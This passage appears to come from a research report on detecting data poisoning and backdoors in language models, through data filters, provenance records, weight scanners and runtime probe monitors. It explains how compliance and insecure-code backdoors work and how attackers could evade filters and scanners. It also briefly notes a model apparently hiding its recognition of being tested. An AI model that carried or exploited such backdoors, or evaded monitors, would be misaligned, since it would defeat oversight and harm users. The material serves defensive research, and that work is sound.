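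A bigger problem is that the calculation gives every poisoned document the same chance of removal. Real filters almost always catch some kinds of poison and rarely catch others. Draganov and colleagues' word-frequency filter and their reviewing model each caught every poisoned example in an older backdoor dataset. Against the new poison, no filter in their main comparison flagged more than 6% of examples, even when the reviewing model had a full description of the attack and its target. The basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so they were no better than chance at detecting the new poison.

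The paper lists 11 data-level defences that failed, including a control that removed 10% of examples at random. Some of the defences partly worked. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison stopped one of four attacks on GPT-4.1 Mini. Having another model reword every reply cut the rate at which GPT-4.1 Mini named one politician as its favourite from 78% to 24%, but the rate for the target country rose from 36% to 52%.

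The attacker in these tests had far more control than most real attackers would. Draganov and colleagues poisoned every reply in the fine-tuning set in their main experiments, and half of the replies in the version with a trigger. Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, the effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, so mixing in clean data weakened it. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether such poison could teach a model to accept requests.

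An attacker who knows how a filter works can look for what it misses, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping its details secret and dividing them among teams. They acknowledge that this slows the work, concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system, and may produce worse filters. They also suggest regularly planting known bad examples to check that the filter still catches them. This would reveal a broken or sabotaged filter, but it wouldn't show whether the filter misses kinds of poison that nobody thought to plant.

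### Provenance records

A provenance record shows where data came from and who changed it. Banerjee and Aarne would record the URL and collection time of web text, the model that produced any model-written text, and, for all data, every later edit or filtering step. To protect the data and the record, they recommend using write-once storage, requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset, and regularly comparing checksums.

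Such a record could stop the contractor at the refund desk. If the shop computes a checksum for each decision on the day staff make it, a later alteration produces a mismatch. The shop can then retrieve the originals instead of working out which approvals look suspicious.

The same record would not reveal that an employee had approved false claims, since the checksum would match the dishonest decision. Provenance shows that data hasn't changed since a certain moment, but it doesn't rule out poisoning before then. A poisoned web page can still have an accurate address and date. For a firm that downloads a public dataset, the record may begin only at the download. Banerjee and Aarne want data companies to be able to prove how they have handled the data they sell, and say that this needs more research.

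Provenance records are more useful once someone has found a bad example, because the developer can then examine everything else from the same person or source. Without them, the developer may have to distrust the whole dataset.

Records of the training itself are harder to keep. Banerjee and Aarne consider storing the parameters, the data batch and other details at every training step, but conclude that this would probably create major storage bottlenecks. They also say that many of these security measures slow work down enough to discourage developers from using them.

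### Rerunning the training data

Testers can rarely guess a trigger, but in most of the experiments described so far, the poisoned examples contained it. Banerjee's proposal to rerun the training data through the finished model relies on this. If the model misbehaves on a few examples that share an unusual feature, that feature may be the trigger.

This would take little computing for a component fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, but a lot for a large model. By a common rule of thumb, processing a text once takes about a third of the computing needed to train on it, so rerunning a full pretraining set would take about a third as much as the original run, plus whatever the model needed to write replies. A developer could start with the post-training data, which is much smaller.

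The check also needs a standard of correct behaviour from outside the dataset. If the refund shop compares the model's decisions with those in the archive, the poisoned records will look fine, because the archive marks the false approval as correct. The shop has to compare the decisions with its written policy, a second reviewer, or a model that never trained on the archive. Banerjee notes that a developer may need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but thinks this might be acceptable because only a few kinds are truly dangerous.

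Reading the archive directly might reveal the same false approvals with less effort. Rerunning its requests on the finished model helps more when the poisoned examples look harmless, as with one-word agreement, because the developer sees what the model does now, and a "yes" followed by a dangerous answer is much easier to notice than a "yes" alone.

Pretraining text adds another difficulty because most of it isn't written as requests. A developer might have to turn each document into a request before questioning the finished model would reveal any poisoning.

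Banerjee describes research in which a model learned both a trigger and a harmful response by generalising from training examples that contained neither, so a rerun could miss both. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects this kind of backdoor. A rerun also misses any poison that an attacker added without leaving it in the record, so the proposal depends on tamper-proof data.

### Defenders with and without a data record

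Forethought organizes its research proposals by how much protection an AI company has. It describes three situations. In each, one team tries to poison a model and another tries to detect the poisoning.

| | Prevents model swaps | Audits the finished model | Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | No | Yes | No |

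Under Plan A, the defenders can filter the data before training and use the stored copy to guide later audits, so an attacker has to get poison past people who can examine every example. Under Plan B, the attacker can add data that nobody recorded, and the defenders have only the finished model to study. Forethought calls loyalties activated by a password "very hard for audits to catch" and expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end. It suspects leading companies are currently in Plan C.

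These judgements come without experiments to test them. Lamerton and Roger's results broadly support the emphasis on data, since a cheap model reading the training set found poison that every audit missed when the auditor did not know which politician was involved. The results count against another of Forethought's judgements, from January 2026, that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. However, a broader loyalty than the one Lamerton and Roger studied might have been easier to catch.

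Forethought suggests several ways to strengthen the defenders under Plan B. They could have more computing power than the attacker, or train the model further after the attacker has finished, as Huang and colleagues did in their experiments with defensive backdoors. They could also test for a specific hidden goal, such as loyalty to a named politician. Lamerton and Roger's level 4 comes close to trying this, and it raised detection only from zero to about 5% of replies.

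Plan A has weaknesses too. An attacker might test poison repeatedly against the company's filter, or use access to a half-trained model to design data that looks innocent. Forethought proposes keeping the filter's details within a small group, and accepting data generated during training only after tracing and vetting its source. *Phantom Transfer*, published a month later, gives some reason to doubt that a complete record is enough, because its reviewing model was given every example and still couldn't pick out the poison.

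Forethought would nevertheless spend about 55% of new research effort on Plan B, 40% on Plan A and 5% on Plan C. It thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, they may have managed only Plan B. Plan C gets little because such research can't prevent model swaps.

### Official requirements

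*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Act turns some ethical principles for AI into binding requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises one of these requirements as a duty to ensure cybersecurity throughout a system's life, with measures against attacks that include data and model poisoning.

The full wording, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate the training data. It also covers pre-trained components, which would include a model that a firm downloads and fine-tunes. But it requires these measures only "where appropriate", and it doesn't set a detection rate or prescribe a particular method. A company could try to comply with filters, provenance records, audits or a combination.

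Article 15 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the law is formally called, sets these dates:

| High-risk system | Requirements apply from |
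|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system put on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that. If public authorities are meant to use it, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hiring tool sold in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. Its provider would have to consider whether retraining it on new job applications counted as a significant change.

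The regulation gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Until those standards exist, companies have little official guidance on which measures against poisoning are appropriate. Even after 2028, Article 15 still won't cover many exposed components, because an ordinary refund desk or coding agent is generally not high-risk under the Act. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention poisoning by name.

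In the United States, Banerjee and Aarne argue that there is no framework with defined security levels and concrete guidance for AI integrity, meaning freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. They want NIST, which has already classified poisoning attacks, to write voluntary standards covering data provenance, access controls and approval by several people. They propose three levels of protection. The lowest should withstand insiders and criminal groups with about ten experienced people and up to $1 million. The highest should withstand a state that can assign 1,000 people and close to $1 billion, but they would postpone this level until the technology it needs matures.

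## Scanning a model's weights for a hidden trigger

A company that downloads a model usually gets its weights (parameters) but not its training data. Questioning the model reveals little unless the auditor already knows what to ask about. An auditor who has the weights can also examine them directly or record the model's internal calculations as it processes text. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a Microsoft scanner that uses these calculations to reconstruct the trigger.

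### Attention and entropy

A language model processes a prompt in successive layers. At each layer, every token takes in information from itself and the tokens before it. Attention is the share that comes from each, and the shares add up to 1. In "the shop refused the refund because it was late", most of the attention from "it" might go to "refund". Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

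Output entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

where each p is the probability of one possible token. If four tokens are equally likely, H = log 4 ≈ 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, H is about 0.17. A request for a poem gives high entropy because a poem can begin in many ways. If a trigger makes the model write the same sentence every time, entropy falls almost to zero.

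### Three signs of a backdoor

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied two backdoors adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. One made models repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the other made them write insecure code.

The first sign is a pattern in the model's attention. When the trigger stood at the start of a prompt, its tokens attended to one another, while later tokens gave it very little attention on average. A chart of attention between tokens shows this as two separate triangles. The low attention from later tokens is more informative than the trigger's own triangle, since the first tokens in any prompt have nothing else to attend to. That attention was close to zero for the fixed sentence and somewhat higher for insecure code, where the model still had to combine the trigger with the programming task. Entropy also fell more for the fixed sentence.

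The second sign is that poisoned models leak their training data. The researchers gave each model only the standard text that comes before a user's message and let it continue. The models often wrote out complete poisoned examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts for the fixed-sentence backdoor, depending on the model family, and in 42% to 51% for the insecure-code backdoor.

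These rates partly reflect how much poison the models received. Half of the fine-tuning examples began with the trigger, so even a model that had only learned how user messages usually begin would produce it about half the time. Frequency is probably not the whole explanation, because the leaked texts matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. But if an attacker had poisoned only 50 of 5,000 examples, frequency alone would put the trigger in 1% of the leaked texts.

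In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked a backdoor of their own for leakage and report only weak evidence of memorisation. About 5% of their training examples contained a trigger. The triggers were defined by meaning rather than exact wording, which could have made them harder to extract.

The third sign is that part of a trigger often works, so a scan can succeed without recovering the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

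Backdoors that make models comply with harmful requests can be just as imprecise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also made two poisoned chat models give harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama model refused most harmful requests that contained a phrase similar to its trigger, so a defender can't count on a backdoor being imprecise.

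### From leaked text to a ranked list

The scan first collects 510 leaked texts, each generated with different settings for how the model chooses its next token. It then groups texts that share sequences of characters. It keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the texts in each group, and sends those from the largest group to the next step.

Next, the scanner cuts these pieces into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few prompts and calculates

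score = γA + δE + ζD.

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. E is the entropy of the output, adjusted to penalise candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token. D is the average log-probability of the reply the model would have given without the candidate, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

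Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, it gives the model 24 simple questions with and without the candidate and measures how similar the replies are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies to different questions normally differ, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner flags the model if the similarity changes by more than 0.5. For the insecure-code backdoor, a separate program checks the replies for security flaws, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure replies.

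The scan needs no knowledge of the trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues adjusted it to the target behaviour, despite writing that it needs no knowledge of either. They weighted entropy at 0.6 and attention at 0.2 for the fixed sentence, swapped those weights for insecure code, and used a different final test for each. A defender who doesn't know which behaviour to expect would have to run several versions, and would still have no test for a behaviour that nobody had thought of.

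### Detection and false alarms

The researchers tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Model family | Fixed sentence: detected | Insecure code: detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
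| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

In three of the five fixed-sentence misses, the scoring step gave pieces of the hostile sentence higher scores than the trigger. In the other two, the grouping step had already dropped the trigger.

All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger and response, but they differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The 88% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, and the rate for other backdoors could be quite different.

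The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. This is a small sample, and a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would still pass all 13 with probability 0.8^13, or about 5.5%. On a public repository, even a low rate would create a lot of work. At 1%, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 models in a clean collection of 100,000, which is roughly the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face.

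The clean-model results also cover only the fixed-sentence test, not the insecure-code test. One of the five insecure-code detections came from a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger. The researchers treat it as an approximate trigger, but it might make a clean model write worse code too.

They compared their scanner with two from 2025. BAIT searches for the attacker's fixed output instead of the trigger, because each token of a memorised sentence strongly predicts the next. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them. A model that already has a backdoor tends to copy them more easily.

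| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner did best in every row, though BAIT was fairly close on the two larger models. BAIT's figures may come from a slightly different set of models, because 43% of six models is not a whole number. ICLScan did poorly even though the researchers had given it the exact hostile sentence.

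### Scanning for an acceptance backdoor

Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed output, and that it can miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers a developer plants to identify its own model. The scanner needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through an API. Microsoft recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

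Acceptance backdoors are hard to scan for because a chat model that complies with harmful requests answers each one differently. The published scan would probably miss such a backdoor anyway, because its test questions for the fixed-sentence backdoor are harmless and the model answers them with or without the trigger. A defender would have to replace those questions with requests that the model normally refuses.

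Even then, entropy could mislead the scan. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, while answers vary, so a trigger that turns refusals into answers may raise entropy instead of lowering it.

If a component replies only "approve" or "refuse", a trigger can reverse its answer without changing the entropy of its output. Suppose the component refuses a bad claim with a probability of 97%, and the trigger makes it approve the claim with a probability of 97%. The entropy is about 0.13 in both cases. The log-probability of the original answer falls from log 0.97 ≈ −0.03 to log 0.03 ≈ −3.5, so only that part of the output score would reveal the trigger.

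The final similarity test could fail as well. If all 24 test claims should be refused, the model replies "refuse" to every claim without the trigger and "approve" to every claim with it. The replies match each other in both cases, so the measured change is zero. If half of the claims should be approved, 132 of the 276 pairs of replies match without the trigger, and all of them match with it. The similarity then rises from 0.48 to 1, an increase that barely exceeds the threshold.

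A defender could fix this by counting acceptances instead. The strongest compliance backdoor that Hughes and colleagues planted in Llama-3.1-8B raised harmful compliance from 23% to 82%. With 24 harmful requests, that would be about 6 acceptances without the trigger and 20 with it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say others could add scoring tests for more behaviours. Getting the trigger into the final ten candidates is harder, and their insecure-code results are modest evidence that this can work when the output varies.

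The scan can't begin on a reward model or reranker that only returns a score, because such a model can't write out its training data.

### The smallest change that forces an outcome

Some earlier scanners didn't depend on leaked text. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes one of them, Neural Cleanse, which scans classifiers. For each possible label, it searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the model assign that label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a hidden trigger for it.

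This works well for a classifier with a modest number of labels and a consistent link between trigger and label. Attackers have since designed triggers that vary between inputs to avoid detection. Language models also have too many possible inputs to search directly.

If a component can only approve or refuse, Neural Cleanse has too few labels to show that one of them is unusual, so the auditor would need to compare the component with clean ones that do the same job. A small change that wins approval may also be legitimate. For example, mentioning that an item arrived broken should make a refund more likely.

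Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call accidental shortcuts of this kind "natural Trojans" in the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence programme that began researching backdoors in 2020. They warn that attackers may be able to exploit these shortcuts too. A model in which a scanner finds one therefore has a weakness, but it may not have been attacked.

Reese and colleagues judge that searching for triggers was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew, though it needed a lot of computing power. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster but became much less effective on large, complex models. They consider large language models an unsolved problem for both approaches.

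### Newer scanners

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) revived weight analysis with a method that never runs the suspect model. It starts with the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model made from the same base,

ΔW = W_suspect − W_trusted,

and calculates how strongly this difference acts on each token k:

s(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖.

Here x_k is the token's internal representation in the base model, and the bars denote the size of the result. Fine-tuning strengthens the response to many of the same tokens whatever the task, so Khilar also measures s(k) for pairs of clean fine-tuned models and converts the suspect's value into

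z(k) = (s(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation.

The token with the highest z is the suspected part of the trigger. It did belong to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

These backdoors made the models agree with any wrong answer a user suggested, which resembles accepting a bad request more than repeating a fixed sentence does. The method doesn't depend on predictable output. But all the models answered simple questions about capital cities, and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. The auditor also needs the base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions. An attacker who controlled training and knew the test could keep the trigger from ranking first in both designs that Khilar tried, without weakening the backdoor.

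It is unclear how well the method would work on larger models. Khilar cites research on detecting poisoned adapters (small sets of parameters added to a model) in which accuracy, measured by AUC, fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned adapter higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

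Khilar also reviews proofs that, for some kinds of neural network, an attacker can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will find. These proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights. Someone who can only poison the training data has less control, so the proofs don't rule out a reliable scanner for data poisoning.

Haselhorst and colleagues use another method, which works on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compare the two models on 518 groups of other prompts. The trusted model has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, so the two should differ most on prompts related to it.

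Their tests included three backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The two models differed far more when the trigger was present than on ordinary prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't run that comparison and has to rely on related prompts. These help when the trigger is a topic or attitude, but not when it is an arbitrary string, which has no related prompts.

For compliance backdoors, the auditor may instead see large differences on harmful requests. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that two clean models can also differ on these requests because their developers trained them to refuse in different ways. Their method ranks prompts for a person to investigate, but doesn't determine whether a model is poisoned.

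Two other methods use text that the suspect model generates. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that makes a poisoned model output its trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a detector that feeds a model's output back in as input and doesn't need the weights. The detector's recall on individual prompts was only 19%, it missed one of six model architectures entirely, and it raised two false alarms.

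### Gaperon as a test bed

Researchers mostly test scanners on backdoors they planted by fine-tuning, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did. *Gaperon*, by Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), provides public models they could use instead, with harmless backdoors deliberately planted during pretraining. The French-English models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. One trigger switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 examples, and each model saw every example once.

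| Model size | French trigger works | German trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

These runs used far more text than Souly and colleagues' largest, so they show that a pretraining backdoor can work at a more realistic scale. They don't show whether 250 examples would be enough, because Godey and colleagues used about 100 times as many for each trigger. Apertus, another model family, also has a deliberate language trigger, but Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found in early tests that it did not work reliably. According to their paper, *LLM Forensics*, Apertus's developers had planted only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, which may be why.

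Gaperon would be a useful test for Microsoft's scanner because its output is in a predictable language but varies in content with the prompt. The test would also show whether the leakage step works when the poison is a tiny part of the pretraining text instead of half of a fine-tuning set.

Studies of Gaperon suggest that some backdoors won't look abnormal inside the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for a trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary language choice. Between three and six heads were on both lists, far more than chance would produce. A scanner that looks for unusual components could miss a backdoor that reuses normal ones. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work this way, but a refund model's backdoor could plausibly use the same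 components the model uses to approve honest claims.

The trigger's signal can also be hard to recognise as it passes through the model. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used simple classifiers to identify the language from the 8-billion-parameter model's internal state. In many of the later layers, the classifiers still indicated English, although the trigger had already taken effect and the model was about to write French. The trigger also worked when its three words were rearranged. Five of the six orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the reverse order worked 70% of the time.

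Antoun and colleagues then tried to control the backdoor by changing individual features, which are recurring patterns in the model's internal activity. Many features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch to French. Other features did control the switch. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing a selected set of these reduced switching by up to 79 percentage points, and activating a single one could cause up to 95% of ordinary English prompts to continue in French. The researchers needed to know the trigger to find these features, so a defender would have to reconstruct it before attempting this kind of repair.

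## Monitoring a component in use

An attacker who has planted a backdoor in a component gains nothing until the trigger appears in a real request, so a monitor that checks incoming requests can examine the trigger itself. Data checks and weight scans done before the component is put into use have to find the backdoor while it is inactive, when auditors cannot guess the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne include this kind of monitoring among their four layers of defence because a developer may never be certain that nobody has tampered with a model.

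### What an operator can watch

The operator is the organisation that uses the component, such as the shop with the refund model. A different company may run the model.

| What to watch | What a poisoned acceptance might look like | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An odd signal in the request, or nothing odd if the trigger is an ordinary topic | The operator and the model's host |
| Internal activity | Calculations unlike those for similar requests | Whoever runs the model |
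| Decisions | An approval that the written policy forbids | The operator |
| Effects | Money, data or access going to the wrong place | The operator, its bank and the people affected |

Inputs are easy to store, but the operator doesn't know what to search for. A filter for strange text may catch a trigger that is an arbitrary string, but *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that input filtering fails when the trigger is a meaning. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a common alternative in which the operator alters an input slightly and sees how the model's uncertainty changes. At the refund desk, a claim approved in its original wording but in none of five paraphrases would deserve a closer look. For this check, the shop would have to run the model six times per claim instead of once.

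A company that can access a model only through an API can't record the model's internal activity. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) considers a customer in this position whose supplier has poisoned the model to comply with harmful requests. The customer has to judge each incoming request by querying the model.

A component's effects usually become visible last, but the records of them don't depend on what the model writes. If a coding agent sends a file to an unknown server and leaves this out of its report, the network log still contains the connection.

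### Linear probes

As a model processes a request, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d.

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations at one point in the model and w₁ to w_d are the probe's weights. The probe flags the request if the score reaches a threshold T. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has to calculate the activations anyway.

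In 2024 Anthropic tried such probes on the deliberately backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers built them without using the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour. They took two short texts in which an assistant answers the same yes-or-no question about itself, once in a worrying way and once in a reassuring way, and recorded the activations at the last token of each. The difference between the two lists gave the weights:

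w = h(worrying answer) − h(reassuring answer).

One pair of texts was enough to distinguish requests that set off the backdoor from requests that don't, with an AUROC (also called AUC) of 99.3% on the main test model. The same method worked on the other backdoored models Anthropic tested, including some with a different base model or a different bad behaviour.

The main model wrote insecure code when the trigger accompanied a programming request, but answered other requests normally even with the trigger. The probe separated these cases, so it was responding to the coming misbehaviour and not just to the trigger. The probe also needed only the request, so an operator could have stopped the model before it replied.

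Anthropic was surprised that such a simple method worked and looked for the reason. In the models' middle layers, the difference between requests that would set off the backdoor and those that would not was so large that even some sets of random weights detected it. The best of 1,000 random sets had an AUROC of 95.3%, although a defender without labelled examples could not have known which set to choose. The researchers suspected that their way of planting the backdoors had made the difference unusually large.

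Later results were weaker. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One of the backdoors they studied made models comply with harmful requests. They built detectors from one backdoor and applied them unchanged to others. Probes like those from 2024 had AUROCs of about 0.40 to 0.74, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

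This test was harder than Anthropic's, because Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model. Building a probe requires no triggered examples, so an operator could build a new one for each suspect model and might get better results than Mahmoud and colleagues did.

Individual features of a model's internal activity worked better. The best single feature for each model had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87. This range probably overstates the method's performance, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which feature would do best. A classifier that used ten features, all chosen from the harmful-compliance backdoor, scored between 0.60 and 0.81.

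Other monitors look for any internal activity that differs from that on trusted inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a near-perfect AUROC for one such detector on language models with backdoors planted by fine-tuning. Lasnier and colleagues warn that this approach may miss backdoors learned in pretraining.

Both methods could have difficulty detecting an acceptance backdoor. A chat model has otherwise learned to avoid insecure code and insults, so its activations may well represent them as bad. A refund model trained on false records, however, has learned that a certain signal is a good reason to approve, so its activations during a wrongful approval might look much like those during a legitimate one. None of these studies tested a component of this kind.

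### Setting the threshold

A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless, because AUROC measures how well scores rank requests, while an operator has to choose one threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used a probe to monitor an agent that had read tool results containing injected instructions. The attack was prompt injection, not poisoning, but the statistical problem is the same. The probe's AUROC was 0.922, but with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the injected instruction at least once in ten attempts. With the threshold set for 10%, the actual false alarm rate was 18.7%.

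Thirty-eight cases are few, and Gao calls the test insufficient because the plan required 40. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) got a better result when they looked for deceptive replies in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Shire and Kim (2026) report in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that a probe from that study missed only 4% of deceptive replies on one dataset, with its threshold set for 1% false alarms.

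False alarms also add up when a monitor checks an agent at every step. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless ten-step task is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

An operator who can afford to interrupt 5% of tasks therefore needs a much lower rate per check.

Proving that a threshold meets a low rate takes a lot of harmless data. Gao gives a formula for the smallest number of independent harmless cases, m, that can support a false alarm rate α with 95% confidence:

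m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

This is 59 cases for a rate of 5% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. A large shop can collect that many in a few days, but a hospital department with 20 requests a week would need almost three years. Someone also has to check that the cases are harmless.

A threshold may stop working when the developer updates the model. Shire and Kim fitted probes that flag harmful prompts, set each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, and then applied each probe, with its threshold unchanged, to an updated version of the model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one comparison it fell by at least half, which made the probe more permissive than its operator intended.

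Checking the AUROC would not have revealed the rise in false alarms, because it never changed by more than 0.0058. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank requests, so if an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same but more harmless requests cross the threshold. Shire and Kim fixed this by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold from the resulting scores, which brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase. An operator should reset the threshold this way after every update, including a routine retraining on new refund decisions.

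### Monitors in commercial products

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's experience with probes, which Google uses in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team found that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. Part of the reason is that a basic probe averages its score over all tokens, so one dangerous sentence hardly affects the score of a long document. The team's new designs give more weight to the highest-scoring parts.

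The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model read every request. The team also combined the two methods. A request passes if its probe score is below a lower threshold and counts as an attack if the score is above an upper one, and a language model judges the requests in between. This combination sent about 8% of requests to the language model and made fewer errors than either method alone, although the uncertainty was large.

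These probes are meant to detect dangerous requests rather than backdoors. That could help against a compliance backdoor, because a request for help with a cyberattack is still dangerous with a trigger attached, and the operator doesn't need to know the trigger to block it. But Kramár and colleagues didn't test poisoned models, and poisoning could change the activations that their probes read from the protected model. A separate classifier that reads only the text would not have this weakness, as long as it was trained on different data.

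A wrongful refund request can have the same wording as an honest one. The difference may be in the shop's delivery records, which a monitor doesn't use if it checks only the request.

Newer tools translate internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which one model writes a description of an activation and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a useful description has to carry information about the activation. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or clear, so the team checked its findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases in which Claude had apparently recognised that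 it was being tested but had not written this down.

For a poisoned agent, such a description might mention the trigger or a purpose that is missing from the agent's written reasoning. An operator could then investigate without having to guess either beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that auditing agents with the tool did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and sometimes succeeded without the model's training data.

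In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. The interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It is interested in them partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. The monitors are meant for unwanted behaviour in general, and the post gives no detection rate for poisoned models.

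### A thousand false alarms for nine real ones

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when triggered requests are rare. Suppose that a component receives a million requests, of which ten contain the trigger. A monitor catches 90% of triggered requests and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The expected numbers are

real alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.

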